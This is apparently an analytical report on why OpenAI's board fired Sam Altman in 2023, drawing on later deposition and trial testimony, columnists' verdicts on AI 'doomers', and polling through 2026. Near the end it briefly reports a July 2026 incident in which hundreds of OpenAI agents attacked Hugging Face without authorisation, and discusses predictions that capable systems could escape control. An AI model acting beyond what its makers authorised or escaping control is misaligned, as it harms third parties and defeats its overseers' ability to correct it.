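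One section did concern safety, specifically whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in November 2023, needed review by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). But even there, Sutskever was accusing Altman of lying. He titled the section "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to the company lawyer Jason Kwon. He also admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

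The timing also counts against a sudden alarm. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and several departures in 2023, including that of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman in March, brought that about. By November 2023, the main change for Sutskever seems to have been that he could finally count on enough votes, though many people were asking what terrible thing had just happened at OpenAI.

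In his deposition, Sutskever said that "planning" was the wrong word because removing Altman had not seemed feasible, and that he assembled the memo after the outside directors asked for supporting screenshots. His account was vaguer than Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), which suggests a long investigation.

Sutskever's deposition also showed how weakly he had sourced his memo. Most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. The memo claimed that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, which Altman denies. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He didn't speak to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo either. When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked why he had not talked to the people the memo named, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had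 since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that the process that led to the firing was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

Sutskever was also an unlikely ally for Toner, which undermines the idea that a united group of doomers carried out the firing. In October 2023, about a month before he voted with her to fire Altman, he thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish the article in which she praised Anthropic. At one point he had supported removing her from the board.

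One episode in the deposition suggests that some of the directors cared about who was building AGI and how. Over the weekend after the firing, they discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever could not remember which side had proposed it. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, especially Toner. The talks ended quickly over practical obstacles. The directors may have liked the idea for safety's sake, since Anthropic presents itself as the more careful company. But OpenAI's staff were in revolt and it had no permanent chief executive, so the directors may also have wanted leaders who knew how to run an AI laboratory. The talks happened after the vote, so they are only indirect evidence of what led to it.

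### What Toner, McCauley and Murati told the court

The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity, and OpenAI answered that Musk had wanted to control it himself. Musk's lawyers therefore wanted the jury to distrust Altman, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how they used former colleagues' testimony against him. That is why so much evidence about the firing came out and why the jury heard so much about Altman's honesty.

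Toner, appearing by video on 6 May, said that the directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior" to mean "no one single cause", and that the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Her account makes it unlikely that a secret breakthrough such as Q* led to the firing, as stories in 2023 had suggested.

But her examples repeatedly concerned safety. According to Local News Matters (2026), she testified that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. She learned that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the approval of the Deployment Safety Board. When OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review by that body, Altman told the directors that it did not need one. She had become used to the directors "not being informed about things".

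She also explained why a board might depend so heavily on being told the truth. She said making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", which Robertson and colleagues took to mean that nobody has a clear-cut way to test whether a model is safe. Directors who cannot check a model's safety themselves have to rely on the people and procedures that do, and on an honest account of whether anyone followed those procedures. Toner thought the safety board's methods had become only "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

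The jury saw McCauley's video the next day. Piedmont Exedra reports that she spoke of "buckets of concerns", namely lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior managers. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She added that the directors had begun to doubt whether they were really overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". She thought the board was unprepared for a future danger, but did not say that OpenAI already had a model too dangerous to release.

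David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers had hired as an expert, drew the clearest link between candour and safety. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told people that it needed none. Schizer said that no board could accept this from its chief executive, even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was central to OpenAI's mission. He was paid $1,500 an hour and was judging facts that Musk's side had supplied. Still, his answer shows how the directors could have fired Altman for a safety reason without thinking that any product was unsafe.

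Murati's evidence is the hardest to reconcile with any one account of the firing. In testimony described in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", and that he had undermined her and was at times deceptive. Futurism's *Under Oath* adds that he had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Yet she wanted him to stay as chief executive. She had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and thought they had not followed a trustworthy process.

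The person who supplied most of Sutskever's evidence opposed what the directors did with it. She feared that the company was about to fall apart, and perhaps she thought Altman's faults were tolerable or that the directors could have corrected them another way. She said his faults persisted after he returned. Her example shows that someone could believe the charges against Altman, including the one about the safety review, and still not think they justified firing him.

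### How Altman answered

Altman testified on 12 May. Molo asked whether Altman agreed with the testimony of Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley that he had lied to them or misled them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he also denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying".

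Altman complained, reasonably, that the directors had barely explained why they fired him. According to Quartz (2026), they had told him only that he had been less than forthcoming. WilmerHale had already criticised them for not letting him respond. Sutskever's testimony suggests they deserved that criticism, since they relied on a memo whose author had not spoken to most of the people it named.

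Altman's phrase "breakdown in trust", which OpenAI also used for the lawyers' conclusion, leaves open whether the directors were right to stop trusting him. Four of his former colleagues contradict him on that question, but their accounts are not independent. Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, and the outside directors relied in part on Sutskever's memo. All four also have interests of their own. Murati now runs a rival AI company, Toner and McCauley lost their seats over the affair, and Sutskever still holds a stake in OpenAI and thinks the company is probably paying his legal fees.

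Those interests didn't all favor discrediting Altman, though. Sutskever and Murati both supported his return, and Sutskever's shares in OpenAI gave him no reason to make its chief executive look dishonest. Some of the charges also rest on first-hand experience. Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, testified that "the entire board" had been extremely concerned that nobody told them about it beforehand, which supports Toner's account.

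Shortly before the trial, the *New Yorker* had reported that Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020, wrote in his private notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". He too runs a competitor, but he wrote about Altman independently of Sutskever's memo. His notes also record an argument about safety in 2019, when he insisted that OpenAI promise to stop competing with any company that was closer to building AGI safely and to help it instead. As that year's deal with Microsoft closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto any such merger.

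The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI does not settle why the board fired Altman or whether he had misled the directors. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned Musk's donations and OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the court did not have to decide either question.

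### Which motive fits the evidence

Very little evidence suggests that the directors fired Altman over a particular danger. Toner denied under oath that there was any single cause. Shear and the outside lawyers agreed with her, as did Klein's sources on both sides. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year and could not say whether the one model in dispute had skipped its review. GPT-4 Turbo went on sale and caused no disaster. If the directors had discovered something frightening, they would have had a powerful answer to the 743 employees who threatened to leave, but they never gave such an answer.

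The board members' silence doesn't settle whether safety was the reason, because they were silent about everything. Hagey reports that they held back partly to protect Murati, who had given them much of their evidence. That evidence was about how Altman treated people and what he told them, not about a secret technology.

The best-supported explanation for the firing is that the directors distrusted Altman's candour. They gave this reason the day they fired him, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley repeated it under oath more than two years later. Even OpenAI's own review found that trust had broken down.

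It is harder to say how far safety was the reason the distrust mattered, but for Toner and McCauley it was probably a large part. Toner wrote on 29 November 2023, long before anyone questioned her under oath, that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and a board with no investors to protect had little to supervise except the mission. The examples she and Hagey give of false or missing information about safety reviews also fit this reading. Toner's early statement makes it less likely that she and McCauley invented the connection afterwards to make the firing look nobler than a dispute over workplace conduct.

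Sutskever's case is less clear. His memo reads mostly as a complaint about a bad manager, while his remark in Hao's book is about who should control AGI. By 2025 he sounded resigned on that subject, telling OpenAI's lawyer that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that choosing such a person would be like choosing between politicians. D'Angelo probably asked for the screenshots, but that doesn't explain why he wanted them. The four directors probably voted to fire Altman for different reasons.

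The most defensible account is that the directors fired Altman because they no longer believed him, and that at least two of them thought this was intolerable in a company building AGI. Lightcap was right that they had not objected to a specific safety practice. He did not claim that safety was irrelevant, though some people concluded that from his statement.

### What happens to the columnists' readings

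Roose, the *Daily Beast* and Malik all relied on the motive with the least support, that the directors acted on a particular danger. If the directors had done so, Roose's contest between Team Capitalism and Team Leviathan would be close to the truth, and Malik's remark that dread of extinction "seems to have driven" the firing would be right. The *Daily Beast* would also be right about the board's motive, though it would still have to show that the fear was foolish.

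If the directors instead fired Altman only because they distrusted him, and would have done so at any company, then the dispute was not about caution. Acemoglu and Johnson's "most likely interpretation", that it was about commercial haste, would be wrong, and so would Orlowski's account of a cult meeting reality. Toner and McCauley's claim in *The Economist* that self-governance cannot withstand the profit motive would be somewhat weaker, but Levine's explanation of how the board lost would still hold.

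The best-supported account is that the board's distrust of Altman mattered partly because of safety, which supports a weaker form of Roose's argument. The directors were trying to keep the power to find out what the company was doing, which they would need if they ever wanted to slow AI down. No one has shown that they were trying to slow it down that week. Microsoft and the employees defeated the directors' attempt, but they did not necessarily oppose caution, and few of the employees can have known that this power was at stake.

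Salib had little evidence in May 2024 when he wrote that the board doubted whether Altman would share "safety-relevant information", but Toner has since sworn to something very similar. The testimony gives less support to his reasoning, which relied on the resignations. When Molo asked Sutskever why he had left OpenAI, Sutskever said he "had a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and did not mention safety. Leike's complaint about shiny products does not depend on this testimony, because he was describing what he had seen in his own job.

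Critics of the doomers can also still defend part of their argument. Toner and McCauley were probably less forgiving of Altman because they thought AI could be catastrophic. Stuttaford, who wanted AI companies to have ordinary boards, could argue that such a board would have weighed Altman's faults against an $86 billion valuation and kept him, perhaps with a warning. He may well be right, but anyone who thinks the technology is dangerous will reply that this is why OpenAI's founders did not want an ordinary board. The testimony cannot settle that disagreement, because both sides can accept all of it.

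Klein's argument that the board could not enforce its decision holds whichever of the three motives the board had. Altman has said much the same. In a podcast interview that Musk's lawyers brought up at the trial, he said the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this "its own kind of governance failure", according to California Insider.

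Whatever the directors' motive for firing Altman, the writers who thought the dispute over AI doom hid a struggle for power can also cite the trial. Altman testified that he opposed Musk's bid for control because he did not think one person should control AGI. He now runs both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees. When Molo asked whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line, Altman said, "I have no present intent of doing so."

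David Brooks had rested more hope on Altman's character than any other columnist had. The testimony weakens that hope even if safety had nothing to do with the firing, because a company that relies on its leader's restraint also relies on him to tell people what he is doing. Altman told the court that he had agreed to return only if the old directors were replaced by a "stable" board that "would work with me".

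## Whether those who warn of catastrophe lost or gained standing

Columnists treated the firing, and later the resignations, as tests of whether anyone should believe those who warn of catastrophe, though the directors' testimony has no bearing on how likely AI is to kill people. When they wrote that doomers had lost or gained credibility, they could mean power (the ability to change what companies and governments do), reputation (how much columnists and the public respect these people and share their worry), or being right about the danger.

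Influence within AI companies, public opinion and how dangerous AI is can change independently. OpenAI's directors lost their seats because the staff threatened to leave, which had no immediate effect on whatever danger AI posed. Most of the public could also come to fear extinction from AI while every company carried on as before.

Roose, Dunn, Levine and Klein wrote about power, but Klein thought the crisis had exposed how little the directors ever had, in which case they had not lost much. Orlowski thought the firing had damaged the doomers on every count, though nearly all his evidence concerned their influence and their odd beliefs. Malik, White and Doctorow thought the doomers' reputation was already too high, because they received attention that should have gone to people AI harms today. Salib and others who read the May 2024 departures as a warning from insiders thought the departing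 researchers had earned more trust, a gain in reputation that leaves open whether they were right about superhuman machines.

### The columnists' verdicts

The table below sorts the main opinion columns by the writer's verdict on people who warn of catastrophe. "Discredited" means the writer counted the episode against them, and "vindicated" means the writer counted it in their favour. "Beside the point" means the writer thought the argument over doom distracted from something more important. "Undecided" means the writer judged the company or the board but not the fear of catastrophe.

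| Author | Outlet | Kind of column | Date | Verdict on the doomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton | Platformer | Newsletter | 20 November 2023 | Undecided |
| Roberts | Fortune | Staff column | 20 November 2023 | Discredited, in reputation |
| Levine | Bloomberg Opinion | Staff opinion | 21 November 2023 | Undecided |
| Klein | The New York Times | Staff opinion | 22 November 2023 | Undecided |
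| Roose | The New York Times | News-side column | November 2023 | Undecided, though they lost power |
| Brooks | The New York Times | Staff opinion | November 2023 | Undecided |
| Acemoglu and Johnson | Los Angeles Times | Guest essay | November 2023 | Beside the point |
| Orlowski | Spiked | Magazine column | November 2023 | Discredited |
| Cowen | Bloomberg | Opinion column | November 2023 | Undecided |
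| White | Citation Needed | Newsletter | November 2023 | Beside the point |
| Malik | The Observer | Opinion column | 26 November 2023 | Beside the point |
| Doctorow | Pluralistic | Newsletter | 27 November 2023 | Beside the point |
| Salib | Lawfare | Guest essay | May 2024 | Vindicated |
| Newton | Platformer | Newsletter | May 2024 | Vindicated about OpenAI, undecided about catastrophe |
| Cowen | Bloomberg | Opinion column | May 2024 | Discredited, mainly as a political force |
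| Warzel | The Atlantic | Staff column | May 2024 | Beside the point |
| Toner and McCauley | The Economist | Guest essay | 26 May 2024 | Vindicated |

This report includes these columns because each states one of the five readings clearly. They are not a representative sample. All are in English, most come from American outlets, and famous writers were more likely to be included. Choosing columns this way also guarantees a spread of verdicts, so the number of rows for each verdict doesn't show how common it was in the press. Several writers, including Levine, had some sympathy for both sides and would probably object to a one-word summary.

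Newton and Cowen each appear twice. Over the same six months of following OpenAI, Newton grew more sympathetic to people who work on safety, while Cowen grew more dismissive of their movement.

The "vindicated" verdicts all date from May 2024. A columnist may have thought in November 2023 that the firing proved the doomers right, but that would have been hard to argue, since the directors had given no reasons that anyone could check. Leike did give reasons, and that difference probably influenced the verdicts more than any change in what people knew about AI.

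### What the public thought

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov (2023) asked more than 20,000 Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. YouGov pointed out that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. It has repeated the question several times since, including on the Monday of the board crisis.

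| Poll | People asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| YouGov, 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| YouGov, 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | 39% |
| YouGov, 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| YouGov, 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

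The November 2023 figure rests on the assumption that YouGov listed the answers in the same order as in April. The dates and sample for late 2024 come from MarketingProfs, a trade site.

The polls are badly timed to show whether either episode discredited the doomers. Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and December 2024, and a fall that large is unlikely to be chance. But the crisis was still going on when YouGov polled people on 20 November 2023, and many respondents may not have heard of it. The polls on either side of Leike's resignation are more than eight months apart and differ by only three points. Chance alone could explain that difference, because a poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of roughly four points.

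Until the end of 2024, the figures fit Read's prediction that using ChatGPT would make it harder to fear doom, though that doesn't prove he was right about the cause. They stopped fitting in 2025. According to YouGov, concern was still only 37 percent in March, but it then rose six points in three months.

Answers to a broader question changed even less. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said they were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, before the board crisis. It was 51 percent in August 2024, three months after the superalignment team closed, and 52 percent again in June 2026. Pew's question covers every kind of worry about AI, so fear of extinction could have changed without affecting the total. Still, if the crisis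 or the resignations had changed how Americans in general felt about AI, the 2023 and 2024 results should differ by more than one point.

People can also become more negative about AI while fearing extinction less. In June 2023, 35 percent of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society. By March 2024, 42 percent expected negative effects, but fewer people than before were worried about the end of humanity (YouGov, 2024). Malik and White would have found this encouraging, since they wanted the public to worry about ordinary harms.

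Worry about AI does not easily turn into political power. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A politician could ignore the fear of those voters without losing many of them. The title's "don't care" is an overstatement, because a voter may care about extinction but consider rent more urgent, or may think that no politician can prevent it.

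### What studies of the press can show

Researchers have analysed thousands of news articles about AI, but none of the studies below isolates the effect of the board crisis or the resignations. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* came out in January 2024, before the resignations. The older studies it reviews differ even on whether coverage was friendly. One found that the tone was growing more critical in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, while another found that most AI news between 1956 and 2018 was positive.

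*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used frame semantics, a method that sorts sentences by the kind of situation their words evoke. It found a very large increase in coverage of AI, including at outlets that had hardly written about it before. To save computing time, the researchers analysed only sentences that mention AI explicitly. They cautioned that their counts cannot establish what caused a change.

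Two later studies looked at which risks journalists write about. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted articles from several countries into risk categories drawn up at MIT and calculated the share of each country's articles that covered each one. The shares differed between countries by more than chance would explain in every category except privacy and security. The study also compared American outlets by their politics. Earlier research on that subject had produced mixed results, according to *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025).

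*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a news analysis whose categories come closest to the columnists' quarrel. The analysis proposed four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks and balanced risks. But a count of articles about existential risk would include both Orlowski's mockery and Salib's warning, so it would measure attention rather than respect. The doomers got a great deal of attention in November 2023 from people who thought them ridiculous. Measuring a change in their reputation would require recording how each article treats the people who warn, week by week, before and after each episode. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effects of the news about OpenAI from those of ChatGPT's growth and the news about other companies.

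### How later writers used the episodes

Editors soon began to combine the May 2024 departures from OpenAI with Cowen's claim that the AI safety movement was dead. *The AI safety movement is waning* (Capelouto, 2024), a Semafor briefing from 21 May, summarised his argument and covered the departures in the next item. A reader could easily have taken the departures as evidence for Cowen's claim, although his argument did not depend on them.

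Capelouto's other evidence of decline was an AI summit in Seoul that had far fewer guests than the British one six months earlier. Chris Stokel-Walker, a technology journalist quoted in the briefing, thought progress towards a global agreement was faltering. But 16 leading AI companies made new safety commitments at the summit, and European ministers approved the EU's AI law on the same day. The law covers much more than catastrophic risk, and the companies' commitments were only promises. Even so, the week was mixed for the movement's influence, and the briefing's headline exaggerated the decline by suggesting that the movement might already be dead.

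Klein soon dropped the idea that a disagreement about safety led to the firing, but his conclusion about companies didn't depend on it. Cowen's later claim that hardly anything can stop AI would hold even if the doomers were popular and correct.

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay in *Palladium*, Landau-Taylor (2025) agreed with Orlowski that the doomers had become powerful, and thought they were still gaining power. One longtime effective altruist ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the American government, and Open Philanthropy had given about $15 million to AI policy groups in 2024 alone. But Landau-Taylor called their record at steering AI "abysmal" because he believed they had sped up the technology they feared.

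Landau-Taylor supported this with a history of the industry's funding and friendships. DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, got its first investor through an event run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, and Landau-Taylor considers Yudkowsky the movement's father. OpenAI's founders took inspiration from Yudkowsky's arguments and from a conference on AI risk. Open Philanthropy then helped fund OpenAI, and people who thought OpenAI too careless left to start Anthropic, which became another competitor. For years the movement also sent talented recruits to all these companies. On this account, the attempt to "eject" Altman was one more failure by people who had helped create OpenAI.

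Much of this is persuasive, and it is a more interesting charge than that doomers are silly. But it concerns their power, not whether their claims are true. Someone could accept Landau-Taylor's whole history and conclude that the doomers were right about the danger and made it worse. He himself rates the premises of the case for doom anywhere from "pretty likely but not proven" to "very unlikely but not disproven", and sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon.

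Landau-Taylor's account of the board crisis is weaker. He wrote before Sutskever's deposition and the trial, and he treated the firing as the doomers' project, which Toner "may have instigated". The testimony points to mixed motives. He also wrote that OpenAI forced Sutskever out, but Sutskever testified that he left to pursue a new idea. The larger claim can't be tested, because nobody can know what would have happened if no doomer had ever funded a laboratory. Google and Meta had money and AI researchers of their own, so they might have built similar systems a little later.

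He also predicts that the strategy will fail again in Washington. If the doomers convince the American government that AI is overwhelmingly powerful, he expects it to fund military research instead of slowing anything down. He argues that slowing down would not help anyway, because American institutions are getting worse and would handle superintelligence less competently in ten years than now. Many people who want a delay, however, hope it will let research on controlling AI catch up, and that research can progress even while governments decline. His warning about the military is harder to dismiss, since officials who think a technology is decisive usually want it before their enemies do.

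In April 2026, Van Badham put the firing to another use, asking who has power, who should have it, and what people can do when the wrong person gets it. *AI products are reaching further into our lives* (2026), her Guardian column about the *New Yorker* investigation, said the directors had doubted that they could trust Altman. Altman then gathered a "war room" of publicists and investors to defend his reputation. By the time of the column, OpenAI was worth $852 billion on paper, and its products were in phones, police work and defence contracts.

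Badham's questions are close to Malik's, but Malik thought the directors tried to remove Altman because they feared human extinction, while Badham began from their distrust of Altman himself. Her reading is kinder to the directors and closer to what they later said under oath. It doesn't support the idea that AI might kill everyone, because a reader can think Toner was right about Altman without having any opinion about superintelligence.

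### The resignations of 2026

In February 2026 several people left AI companies. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in an open letter that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other crises, and said he would study poetry. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a *New York Times* essay that criticised the company's advertising plans. OpenAI also broke up its seven-person mission alignment team that month.

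Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* grouped these events with Leike's resignation and attributed them all to companies' unwillingness to put safety ahead of growth. The site is unsigned and doesn't show what established newspapers thought, but its argument extends Salib's from one company to the whole industry. If researchers lose faith in several companies with different chief executives, Altman's character can't be the whole explanation.

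The breadth of the site's piece made it less precise. Hitzig objected to advertising, and Sharma's letter ranged well beyond AI. The piece also counts the loss of nearly half of xAI's founders without giving their reasons. Leike's complaint was narrower, about computing power and preparation for the next models, and outsiders could check some of it. Compared with his complaint, a list of everyone who has left an AI company unhappy is weaker evidence that any company is neglecting catastrophic risk.

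The departing employees had also found a better platform. Leike posted on X, and columnists interpreted his posts. Hitzig wrote for a newspaper's opinion pages herself, and David Robinson wrote in *The Atlantic* when he left OpenAI's safety team. Editors evidently thought readers wanted to hear from them directly, which suggests some gain in reputation. Part of the commentary on the departures now comes from the people who left, so readers get more testimony but have to look elsewhere for independent judgement.

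By September 2026, current and former Anthropic employees were warning that AI could kill everyone, according to *Poll* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet Blaze Media. The article credits them with prompting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to call for slower development, and reports that Altman and Musk agreed with him. When Altman and Brockman responded to Leike in May 2024, they promised more careful testing but did not suggest that the whole industry slow down.

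The press still disagreed about the people giving the warnings, and The Dossier's attack on the movement dates from that month. But the subject had changed since May 2024, when several columnists moved on within days to Scarlett Johansson's voice and OpenAI's exit contracts. In September 2026 news organisations commissioned polls on whether AI would destroy humanity. Blaze described a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, run from 13 to 15 September, in which 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Forty-eight percent wanted development to pause and 31 percent wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not to stop it.

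Blaze concluded from a single poll that people were "growing leery" of AI. One poll cannot show a change over time, and this one came during a burst of alarming headlines, when worry would be highest.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 explain the recovery

A sceptic could accept that the doomers' standing improved but deny that Leike, Toner or anyone else at OpenAI deserves the credit. On this view, people became frightened because AI systems did frightening things, most obviously when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

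This cannot be the whole explanation, because the share of people in YouGov's polls who feared extinction had already risen from 36 to 45 percent by the beginning of April 2026, more than three months before the attack, and most of the rise had happened by June 2025. Opinion of AI also worsened more generally. YouGov (2025) reported that the share of Americans who expected AI to harm society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent the following June, and that more people worried about deepfakes, dependence on technology and false information. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) described a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026 in which 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Gallup (2026) found that only 5 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to create jobs on balance, down from 14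 percent in 2025.

The recovery therefore began too early for the incidents to have caused it, but OpenAI's two episodes don't explain it well either. It started about a year after Leike resigned, and before people learned more about the firing from Sutskever's deposition or the trial. Ordinary experience with AI and fear for their jobs may have made people readier to believe the worst about AI.

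Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, while YouGov asked whether it "will" end the human race. More people will agree to the milder wording in any month, so the difference from YouGov's 45 percent can't simply be credited to the incidents. When Quinnipiac repeated its March question about harm in daily life, the figure was 53 percent, slightly lower than before the incidents.

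The change also differed by political leaning. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44. Both groups could read about the same resignations and the same attack, so something else, perhaps the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI, must help explain why only liberals became more afraid. Politico's poll found a smaller gap, with equal shares of left and right thinking that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

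Quinnipiac's respondents did not fully share the doomers' priorities. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Seventy-four percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which reflects poorly on executives who warn of catastrophe while building the systems. Eighty-six percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Most respondents could therefore have agreed with Malik about who is dangerous and with Toner about the need for outside rules.

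The incidents may have done more for the standing of the doomers inside the companies. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, described *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of 28 July signed by 1,324 employees of leading AI companies. Sutskever, Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were among the signers. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. The 2024 letter on the right to warn had only 13 signers, some of them anonymous.

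That is a striking change in what employees feel able to say, but the two letters asked for different things. The 2024 signers wanted protection from their employers, while some of the 2026 signers were the employers. According to Willison, the 2026 signers were mainly concerned about competition combined with AI systems that do AI research. That concern would have been a reason to write even without an attack. Their letter asked for tools to pace development but did not commit any company to using them. Four days earlier, 235 companies had signed a letter defending AI models that anyone can download, and OpenAI later joined them. Many people who fear catastrophe would rather the most powerful models not be released that way.

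The incidents matter most as evidence on whether the doomers are right, a question the board crisis did not help answer. Nobody learned in November 2023 how a powerful AI system would behave, because the fight was between people. In July 2026 hundreds of agents did something their makers had not authorised, a kind of failure safety researchers had been predicting for years. Anyone who had dismissed that prediction should now take those researchers more seriously on this point. Their further claim, that more capable systems will escape control for good, remains untested, because people found the July attack and stopped it.
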